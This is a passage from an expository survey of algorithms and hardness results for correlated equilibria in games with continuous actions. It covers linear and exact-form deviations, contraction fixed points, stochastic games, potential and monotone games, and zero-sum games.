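For quadratic payoffs, Anagnostides and colleagues do control the larger quantity, and the dependence on accuracy improves from $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Write $G(x) = -\nabla u(x)$. If $u$ is quadratic, $G$ is linear in $x$, so $d(d+1)$ numbers describe it. If $u$ is concave, $G$ is monotone, meaning that $(G(x) - G(y)) \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$ for all $x$ and $y$. It is therefore enough to find a distribution with

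$$E\bigl[G(x) \cdot (x - \varphi(x))\bigr] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for every monotone linear $G$ of bounded size. In the example above, $G(x) = 2x - 1$ rules out the distribution on 0 and 1, because the left side is $1/2$.

The algorithm nests three ellipsoid methods. The outermost searches over deviations and the middle one over functions $G$. For each $G$, the innermost looks for an action $x$ at which $G(x) \cdot (x - y)$ is at most ε for every action $y$, which means no move from $x$ improves the payoff by more than ε to first order. This includes the move to $\varphi(x)$, so $x$ rules out that $G$. If the innermost method can't find such an action, it finds a pair of actions proving that $G$ isn't monotone. The same approach works for concave payoffs that are polynomials of any fixed degree.

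Both results for concave games need a constant number of players. The algorithms average payoffs over the players' independent choices, and if ten players each mix over 100 actions, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. When payoffs are linear, the average payoffs can be computed from the players' average actions alone. The learning version can estimate the average payoffs from samples because it needs only moderate accuracy.

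### Very high accuracy and contractions

No one knows an algorithm for general concave payoffs whose running time grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that one would be hard to find, because it would also solve the open problem of finding the fixed point of a contraction.

A map $f$ is a contraction in a norm $\|\cdot\|$ if, for some $\gamma > 0$, it shrinks the distance between any two points to at most $1 - \gamma$ times its original value. Such a map has exactly one fixed point, and applying $f$ repeatedly converges to that point. But if $\gamma = 2^{-50}$, halving the distance to the fixed point may take about $8 \times 10^{14}$ steps. An efficient algorithm would have to find a point that $f$ moves by at most $\delta$ in a number of steps polynomial in $d$, $\log(1/\gamma)$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

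The reduction uses a two-player game with payoffs

$$u_1(x,y) = -\|x - y\|, \qquad u_2(x,y) = -\|y - f(x)\|,$$

in which each player has only one deviation, to apply $f$ to their recommendation. Player 1's gain is $\|x-y\| - \|f(x)-y\|$ and player 2's is $\|y-f(x)\| - \|f(y)-f(x)\|$. In the sum, the two middle terms cancel and leave $\|x-y\| - \|f(x)-f(y)\|$, which is at least $\gamma\|x-y\|$. If neither player gains more than ε on average, $x$ and $y$ are therefore within $2\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other on average. Since player 2 also can't gain much by replacing $y$ with $f(y)$, the average distance between $y$ and $f(y)$ is at most $4\varepsilon/\gamma$. Setting $\varepsilon = \delta\gamma/4$ solves the contraction problem.

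The required accuracy is extreme, with ε about $2 \times 10^{-31}$ when $\gamma = \delta = 2^{-50}$. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the algorithm polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and nobody needs an equilibrium in a traffic game to this accuracy. It is of theoretical interest because concave and linear payoffs usually lead to equally hard equilibrium problems, but here concave payoffs appear to be harder.

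The norm in the contraction problem determines the payoff in the game. Efficient algorithms have long been known for contractions in the Euclidean norm, and the corresponding games, which have quadratic payoffs, are also easy to solve. *Polynomial-time computation of $\ell_p$-contraction fixed points for even $p$* (2026) extended the result for contractions to norms based on even powers of the coordinates. For other powers, the methods it lists take time exponential in $d$ or polynomial in $1/\gamma$ or $1/\delta$.

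### How strong the evidence is now

The best-known reason to think the contraction problem was hard came from simple stochastic games, which Condon introduced in the early 1990s. In these games, two players move a token along the arrows of a graph, chance chooses the arrow at some positions, and one player wants the token to reach a target. The winning probabilities from all positions can be approximated to any accuracy by the fixed point of a contraction in the maximum norm, which measures the largest difference in any coordinate. A fast algorithm for finding such fixed points would therefore solve these games, for which nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm.

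Three results in October and November 2026 changed this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games and several related games. The exponent in a quasipolynomial running time grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length, so the time is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. These algorithms rely on the fact that raising the value of one position in a game never lowers the value of another. Contractions in general don't have this property, so the algorithms weakened the evidence from stochastic games but don't apply to the contraction problem itself.

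*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for every contraction in the maximum norm, without requiring the special feature. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and cuts an eighth off every side in each round. It decides which end of a side to cut by solving problems with half as many dimensions and combining many weak answers by voting.

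In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) went further in a paper on stochastic games in which chance moves at only a few positions. They adapt a search procedure from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The procedure uses only whether $f$ raises or lowers each coordinate at the points it tests. With it they prove that one can approximate the fixed point of a maximum-norm contraction in time polynomial in $d$, $\log(1/\gamma)$ and the number of digits. Combined with the reduction from simple stochastic games, this implies a polynomial-time algorithm for those games, though Lu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Their main theorem concerns a stricter kind of algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

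The reduction of Anagnostides and colleagues is still correct, but simple stochastic games no longer give any reason to believe that the contraction problem is hard. The remaining evidence is that no fast algorithm is known for other norms, such as the sum of absolute differences, or for a problem that accepts any norm as part of its input. This evidence is fairly weak, because for every norm based on powers of the coordinates, a polynomial number of evaluations of $f$ already determines an approximate fixed point, and only the computation between evaluations is slow. By contrast, the query lower bound for full correlated equilibria is exponential and doesn't depend on any conjecture. Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether their reduction can be strengthened to start from UEOPL, a whole class of search problems with unique solutions, which would give the result stronger support.

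### Small moves in games without concavity

If payoffs aren't concave, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and computing even an approximate version in which no small move helps is PPAD-hard. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, restricts the size of the deviations as well as their form. A vector field $f$ gives each player a direction $f_i(a)$ at every joint action $a$, and players consider moving a tiny distance in that direction. If a move would leave the action set, only the part that stays inside counts. Up to constants that depend on the game and the field, a distribution $\mu$ is an ε-local correlated equilibrium if

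$$\sum_i \int f_i(a) \cdot \nabla_i u_i(a)\, d\mu(a) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for every field in a chosen family, where $\nabla_i u_i$ is the gradient of player $i$'s payoff in that player's own action.

This condition doesn't rule out profitable large moves. A single player who chooses $x$ from $[-1,1]$ and gets $x^2$ could gain 1 by moving from 0 to either end, but the slope at 0 is zero, so a point mass on 0 is a local equilibrium for every family of fields. In the two-point example, though, small moves do better than linear deviations. The field $f_1(x) = x$ stretches each recommendation slightly, and the integral is $1/2$. Multiplying by $1+\delta$ is a valid small move because players cut off any move past the ends, but it isn't a valid linear deviation of $[-1,1]$.

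Ahunbay calls an equilibrium coarse if every field in the family is the gradient of some function $h$. Such equilibria arise from gradient ascent (gradient descent, if players minimize costs), in which each player repeatedly takes a step of size $\eta_t$ in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. Away from the edges of the action sets, one step changes $h$ by about

$$\eta_t \sum_i \nabla_i h(a^t) \cdot \nabla_i u_i(a^t),$$

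which is $\eta_t$ times the quantity that the equilibrium condition averages. If we draw round $t$ with probability proportional to $\eta_t$, the average is therefore the total change in $h$ divided by the total step size. The total change is bounded. With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the total step size after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the errors from treating steps as infinitely small add up to about $\log T$, so the average falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

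This argument doesn't use concavity. The difficulty is at the boundary of the action set, where players must shorten their steps. Ahunbay joins successive joint actions into a continuous curve, samples from the curve, and proves the rate for sets with smooth boundaries and for some polytopes, including cubes and simplices. The full guarantee requires all players to use the same step sizes. If some don't, it covers only functions $h$ of the actions of the players who do. On an interval, every continuous field that depends only on a player's own action is a gradient, so the guarantee is much stronger there.

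In more than one dimension, some fields aren't gradients, and testing against them can rule out more distributions. In the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, the players' gradients are $y$ and $-x$, so with very small steps the players circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ forever. The uniform distribution on such a circle passes the test for every gradient field. It fails for the field $(y, -x)$, which is not a gradient, because the integral is then the average of $x^2 + y^2$, which is zero only for the point mass on $(0,0)$.

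The circle is still a correlated equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because a player who is recommended $x$ knows the size of $y$ but not its sign. The field $(y,-x)$ rules the circle out by moving player 1 according to player 2's action, which player 1's recommendation doesn't reveal. First-order conditions can therefore be stricter than correlated equilibrium in one respect, even though they ignore large deviations.

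For a finite family of fields that needn't be gradients, Ahunbay gives an algorithm for a closely related equilibrium, which trims the payoff gradients, rather than the fields, at the edge. The number of iterations is on the order of the number of fields divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Each iteration has to find a fixed point for some combination of the fields, which is hard in general but only requires minimizing a quadratic function if the fields are linear, like $(y,-x)$. With a suitable choice of linear fields in matching pennies, the players' actions themselves converge to the equilibrium instead of circling it.

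## Games in which the difficulty disappears

The weaker equilibria avoid the hardness results by allowing fewer deviations. In some classes of game this weakening is unnecessary, either because all the correlated equilibria are simple or because any distribution that passes a simpler test is a correlated equilibrium.

### Games with a single correlated equilibrium

A potential is a function of the joint action that, whenever one player changes their action alone, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, proved that if a game with convex action sets and bounded payoffs has a smooth concave potential, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of joint actions that maximise it. In the matching game, the common payoff $-(x-y)^2$ is the potential, so the correlated equilibria are exactly the distributions that always give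 both players the same recommendation. If the action sets are also compact and the potential is strictly concave, the only correlated equilibrium is a point mass on the potential's unique maximiser, which can be found by ordinary concave maximisation.

Take again the game with payoffs $-x^2 + xy$ and $-y^2 + xy$, in which the best reply is half the opponent's action, and let both players choose from $[-10,10]$. Its potential is $-x^2 + xy - y^2$, which is strictly concave and largest at $(0,0)$. To see why nothing else is an equilibrium, let each player consider playing half of every recommendation. Player 1 gains $\frac34x^2 - \frac12xy$ and player 2 gains $\frac34y^2 - \frac12xy$, which add up to

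$$\tfrac14(x^2+y^2) + \tfrac12(x-y)^2.$$

This is positive everywhere except at $(0,0)$, so under any distribution that doesn't put all its probability on $(0,0)$, at least one player gains on average by deviating. If both correlated regrets are at most ε, the average of $x^2 + y^2$ is at most $8\varepsilon$, so approximate equilibria are also concentrated near $(0,0)$.

The argument needs a deviation that depends on the recommendation. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and recommends $(10,10)$ or $(-10,-10)$. Both players average 0 by obeying, and a player who always plays a fixed action $b$ while the other obeys averages $-b^2$, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who halves each recommendation earns 25.

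Many games have no potential, but a weaker condition is enough. Write $v_i(a)$ for the gradient of player $i$'s payoff in that player's own action. A game is strictly monotone if

$$\sum_i \bigl(v_i(a) - v_i(a')\bigr)\cdot(a_i - a_i') < 0$$

for every two different joint actions $a$ and $a'$. Rosen's uniqueness theorem for Nash equilibria uses this condition, with a positive weight on each player's term. A strictly concave potential implies it. Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, proved that a strictly monotone game has only one correlated equilibrium, a point mass on its Nash equilibrium $a^*$.

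The proof uses the same idea as the example, with a small step towards $a^*$ instead of halving. Such a step by player $i$ changes their payoff at the rate $v_i(a)\cdot(a_i^* - a_i)$. No player can gain by moving from $a^*$, so $v_i(a^*)\cdot(a_i^* - a_i)$ is never negative. Setting $a' = a^*$ in the inequality then shows that the players' rates have a positive sum at every $a$ other than $a^*$. In the geometric description given by *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016), the players' gradients in a monotone game, taken together, point towards the equilibrium.

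These steps are linear deviations, so a linear correlated equilibrium of a strictly monotone game must also be the point mass on $a^*$. The fast algorithms for linear deviations therefore find approximations to the full correlated equilibrium.

The imitation game with $f(x) = 1-x$ has no potential, because raising $y$ makes player 1 want a higher $x$ while raising $x$ makes player 2 want a lower $y$. These effects cancel in the monotonicity sum, leaving $-2(x-x')^2 - 2(y-y')^2$. The game is therefore strictly monotone, and its only correlated equilibrium is at $(1/2,1/2)$.

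The Sioux Falls traffic games that Fang and colleagues tested also appear to be of this kind, by a calculation that isn't in their paper. Suppose a player's cost on a link is their flow times the travel time, which rises with the fourth power of the total traffic. If player $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the traffic on a link and the flows change by $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with sum $Z$, the condition requires

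$$\sum_i z_i^2 + Z^2 + 3Z\sum_i s_i z_i > 0$$

whenever some flow changes. This holds for every division of the traffic among up to four players, and can fail with five. The experiments had two and four players. Under this cost model, each game has exactly one correlated equilibrium, a single joint action, and a list has zero correlated regret only if it contains that joint action and gives it all the weight.

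Monotonicity can be difficult to check when the payoffs are complicated. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) addresses this with sums of squares, which the moment methods also use to check infinitely many replacements at once.

### When even the coarse equilibrium is unique

In some games the constant deviations alone leave only one equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, give a short test for this. Suppose there are a joint action $a^*$ and positive weights $\gamma_i$ such that

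$$\sum_i \gamma_i\bigl[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})\bigr] < 0$$

for every $a \ne a^*$. Averaging over any distribution other than the point mass on $a^*$ keeps the sum negative, so some player would do better by always playing $a_i^*$. In finite games, a pure joint action is the only coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when it passes this test. With a continuum of actions, passing is still sufficient.

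One of their examples is a contest for a prize worth 1, in which two players spend efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$ and divide the prize in proportion to effort. Each gets $a_i/(a_1+a_2) - a_i$. In the Nash equilibrium both spend 1/4 and get 1/4. They would each get 3/8 if they agreed to spend only 1/8, but a player who spent 1/4 instead would get 5/12. To rule out every other scheme, set both weights to 1. Because the two shares add up to 1, the sum in the test splits into one term for each player,

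$$\tfrac34 - a_i - \frac{1}{1+4a_i},$$

which is zero at $a_i = 1/4$ and negative everywhere else. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg extend this to every two-player contest over a fixed prize that has a strict Nash equilibrium without randomization. In such games the test of Fang and colleagues is correct, and players need only keep their constant-deviation regret low.

The quadratic game with payoffs $-x^2+xy$ and $-y^2+xy$ fails the condition with equal weights. The payoffs sum to $-(x-y)^2$, which is zero at $(10,10)$ and $(-10,-10)$, the two joint actions in the coin-toss scheme.

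### Contractions

The hardness proof works by hiding a hard fixed-point problem in the imitation game. If $f$ is a contraction, which shrinks distances to at most $1-\gamma$ times their original values, its fixed sets can't hide anything. In a correlated equilibrium of that game, each $x$ is an average of $y$'s and each $y$ an average of $f(x)$'s. Averaging cannot increase the mean distance from a point, here the fixed point $x^*$ of $f$, so

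$$E|x - x^*| \;\le\; E|y - x^*| \;\le\; E|f(x) - x^*| \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,E|x-x^*|.$$

The mean distance must therefore be zero. By the same reasoning, the points of an ε-fixed set lie within $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of $x^*$ on average, however many there are, so limits on the length of the output no longer matter.

If both players have a correlated regret of at most ε, the mean distance between $x$ and $x^*$ is at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon/\gamma$. The map $f(x) = x/2 + 1/4$ halves the distance to 1/2, so $\gamma = 1/2$ and a regret of 0.0001 gives a mean distance of at most 0.04. Applying this map twenty times from any starting point gets within a millionth of the fixed point. With $\gamma = 0.001$, however, the bound for the same regret is 20, which is uninformative because opposite corners of the cube are only 1 apart.

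If $f$ is a contraction in the Euclidean distance, the imitation game is also strictly monotone, but some maps that are not contractions give strictly monotone games too. When each player chooses a single number, the game is strictly monotone whenever the slope of $f$ stays strictly between $-3$ and 1. The map $1-x$ is not a contraction, but it meets this condition because its slope is $-1$. The doubling map has slope 2 in the middle of the interval, so it does not meet the condition, and its imitation game has a correlated equilibrium away from all the fixed points.

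### Two-player zero-sum games

A zero-sum game can have a huge and complicated set of correlated equilibria, including ones with infinite support, but there is no need to search among them. Take any coarse correlated equilibrium $\mu$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be its marginals, the separate distributions of the two players' recommendations. Write $u$ for player 1's payoff, which is player 2's loss. Neither player gains from a fixed action, so

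$$\max_b u(b,\mu_2) \;\le\; E_\mu[u] \;\le\; \min_c u(\mu_1, c),$$

where $u(b,\mu_2)$ is the average payoff of $b$ against $\mu_2$, and similarly for $u(\mu_1,c)$. If the players draw independently from $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the average payoff lies between the right-hand and left-hand quantities in the opposite order: it is at most the maximum and at least the minimum. All of these numbers must then be equal, so the two marginals form a Nash equilibrium. If each constant-deviation regret is at most ε instead of zero, independent play is a Nash equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$.

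In the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, suppose a mediator recommends $(1,-1/2)$, $(1/2,1)$, $(-1,1/2)$ or $(-1/2,-1)$ with equal probability. Player 1 can infer $y$ from each recommendation and so has a correlated regret of $3/4$. If the mediator keeps the same probabilities for each player's actions but draws them independently, all sixteen combinations occur, neither player learns anything about the other's action, and the regret is zero. The mediator then stores only each player's own distribution. The infinite-support equilibria that Stein and colleagues constructed for this game also become Nash equilibria when the players' actions are drawn independently.

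When $u$ is concave in player 1's action and convex in player 2's, we can also replace each marginal with its average action. By concavity and convexity, this only strengthens the two inequalities above, so the pair of averages is a Nash equilibrium. If each player's action has $d$ coordinates, this equilibrium can be written with $2d$ numbers.

The reduction doesn't need concavity, and learning can produce the marginals. In *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria*, Balandat, Krichene and colleagues (2016) consider zero-sum games on compact action sets of any shape. They prove that if both players' constant-deviation regrets vanish, the average payoff converges to the value of the game and the marginals of play converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Their version of exponential weights uses a probability density over the whole action set, and its regret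 after $t$ rounds is on the order of $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ when the payoffs don't change too fast with the action.

One test game has $u(x,y) = (1+x)(1+y)(1-xy)/(1+xy)^2$ on $[0,1]$. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with density $2/(\pi\sqrt{s}\,(1+s))$ for each player and a value of $4/\pi$. The density is infinite at 0, and the simulated play converges slowly there. Another test game is hide and seek in an L-shaped region, where the payoff depends on the shortest path inside the region. In high dimensions, drawing an action from a density may be hard if the payoffs aren't concave.

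### When every action is a number in an interval

If the players know the payoffs and each chooses one number, each player's grid is small even when there are many players. Ten players with eleven grid points each have about 26 billion joint actions, but the "ellipsoid against hope" method needs only $10 \times 11 \times 10 = 1{,}100$ switching rates, if it can compute average payoffs when the players act independently.

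A recent theorem shows that players on intervals can also do without a grid. Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, ask which deviations a player guards against by simply following the gradient of their payoff. Their answer is the exact-form deviations, those whose displacement is the gradient of some function $\Psi$:

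$$x - \varphi(x) = \nabla\Psi(x).$$

Constant deviations qualify, with $\Psi(x) = |x-b|^2/2$, and so do many nonlinear ones.

The proof uses the same cancelling sum as Ahunbay's result for small moves, with $\Psi$ in the role of $h$. The total first-order gain from the deviation is about the total fall in $\Psi$ divided by the step size $\eta$. Near the edge of the action set, where the player must cut steps short, the correction has a helpful sign because $\varphi$ never leaves the set. If gradients have size at most $G$, $\Psi$ varies by at most $B$, and $\nabla\Psi$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, a suitable $\eta$ gives an average gain of at most

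$$2G\sqrt{LB/T}$$

after $T$ rounds.

When the payoffs are $xy$ and 0 and the mediator recommends $(1/2,1)$ or $(-1/2,-1)$, player 1 gains the full 1/2 by playing $3x - 4x^3$ instead of the recommended $x$. This cubic is an exact-form deviation with $\Psi(x) = x^4 - x^2$, for which $B = 1/4$ and $L = 10$. If player 1 follows the gradient for 1,000 rounds with the step size set for this deviation, the deviation would therefore have gained at most 0.1 per round on average.

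Suppose every player's action set is a closed, bounded interval, and each player's payoff is continuous in the joint action and concave and differentiable in that player's own action. Then a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain from a smooth exact-form deviation. Checking only the smaller class of proximal deviations that Cai and colleagues studied is also enough.

The proof starts with a measurable departure function that has a positive average gain. By Lusin's theorem, this function is continuous on a closed set that contains all but a tiny share of the recommendations, and it extends from there to a continuous function on the whole interval. A Bernstein polynomial then approximates the extended function. Its values are weighted averages of the function's values, so they stay inside the interval. Since the payoffs are continuous, a close enough approximation still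 has a positive gain. Finally, every polynomial displacement in one variable has an antiderivative, which serves as $\Psi$. This part of the proof doesn't use concavity, which matters for the proximal deviations and the learning guarantee.

If players follow their gradients with step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average gain from each fixed smooth deviation goes to zero as $T$ grows, so every limit of the record of play is an exact correlated equilibrium. No player needs a grid or a fixed-point computation.

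The theorem gives no rate, however, because it assumes an error of exactly zero. The bound on learning is uniform only over deviations with common limits on $B$ and $L$, and a sharp departure function needs a large $L$. If the function jumps from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, $L$ is about 100, and the bound guarantees a gain of at most 0.1 only after about 20,000 rounds, or proportionally more for a narrower jump. The correlated regret of the record may therefore still be large at any finite time.

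### Why the argument stops at two dimensions

In one dimension, every continuous displacement is the derivative of some function. In two dimensions, a smooth displacement is a gradient only if its cross-derivatives agree, and a rotation fails this condition. Soleymani and colleagues show that if the displacement has a non-zero integral around some closed loop, an adversary can choose payoffs that repeatedly lead the gradient-following player around that loop. The player's regret against the deviation then grows in proportion to the number of rounds of play.

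A counterexample to the equilibrium theorem has two players who each choose a point in the unit disk. Player 1's payoff is the inner product of their own action with player 2's action rotated a quarter turn clockwise. Player 2 always gets 0. The mediator draws a point $X$ uniformly from the disk and recommends it to both players. Player 1 gets 0 by obeying, since $X$ is perpendicular to its own quarter turn. Player 1 could instead get the length of $X$, which averages 2/3, by playing the point on the edge of the disk a quarter turn clockwise from $X$.

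No exact-form deviation achieves any of this gain. At each point, the gain from such a deviation is the rate at which $\Psi$ changes as one moves anticlockwise around the circle through that point. $\Psi$ returns to its starting value over a full circle, so the gains average to zero. The same calculation works for a flat disk inside any larger action set, so the theorem does not cover even a firm that sets just two prices.

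When the mediator uses only finitely many joint actions, exact-form deviations suffice in every dimension, with zero error. For any finite list of recommendations and replacements, Soleymani and colleagues construct a proximal deviation that moves each recommended action a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its replacement. By concavity, this deviation earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the full gain. This doesn't solve the problem for learning, even though every record of play is finite, because $\alpha$ may have to shrink as the recommended actions get closer together. A small regret against the partial move then allows a large gain from the full one.

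The problem on the disk can be detected with linear deviations. A quarter turn clockwise maps the disk linearly to itself and earns player 1 the average of $|X|^2$, which is 1/2.
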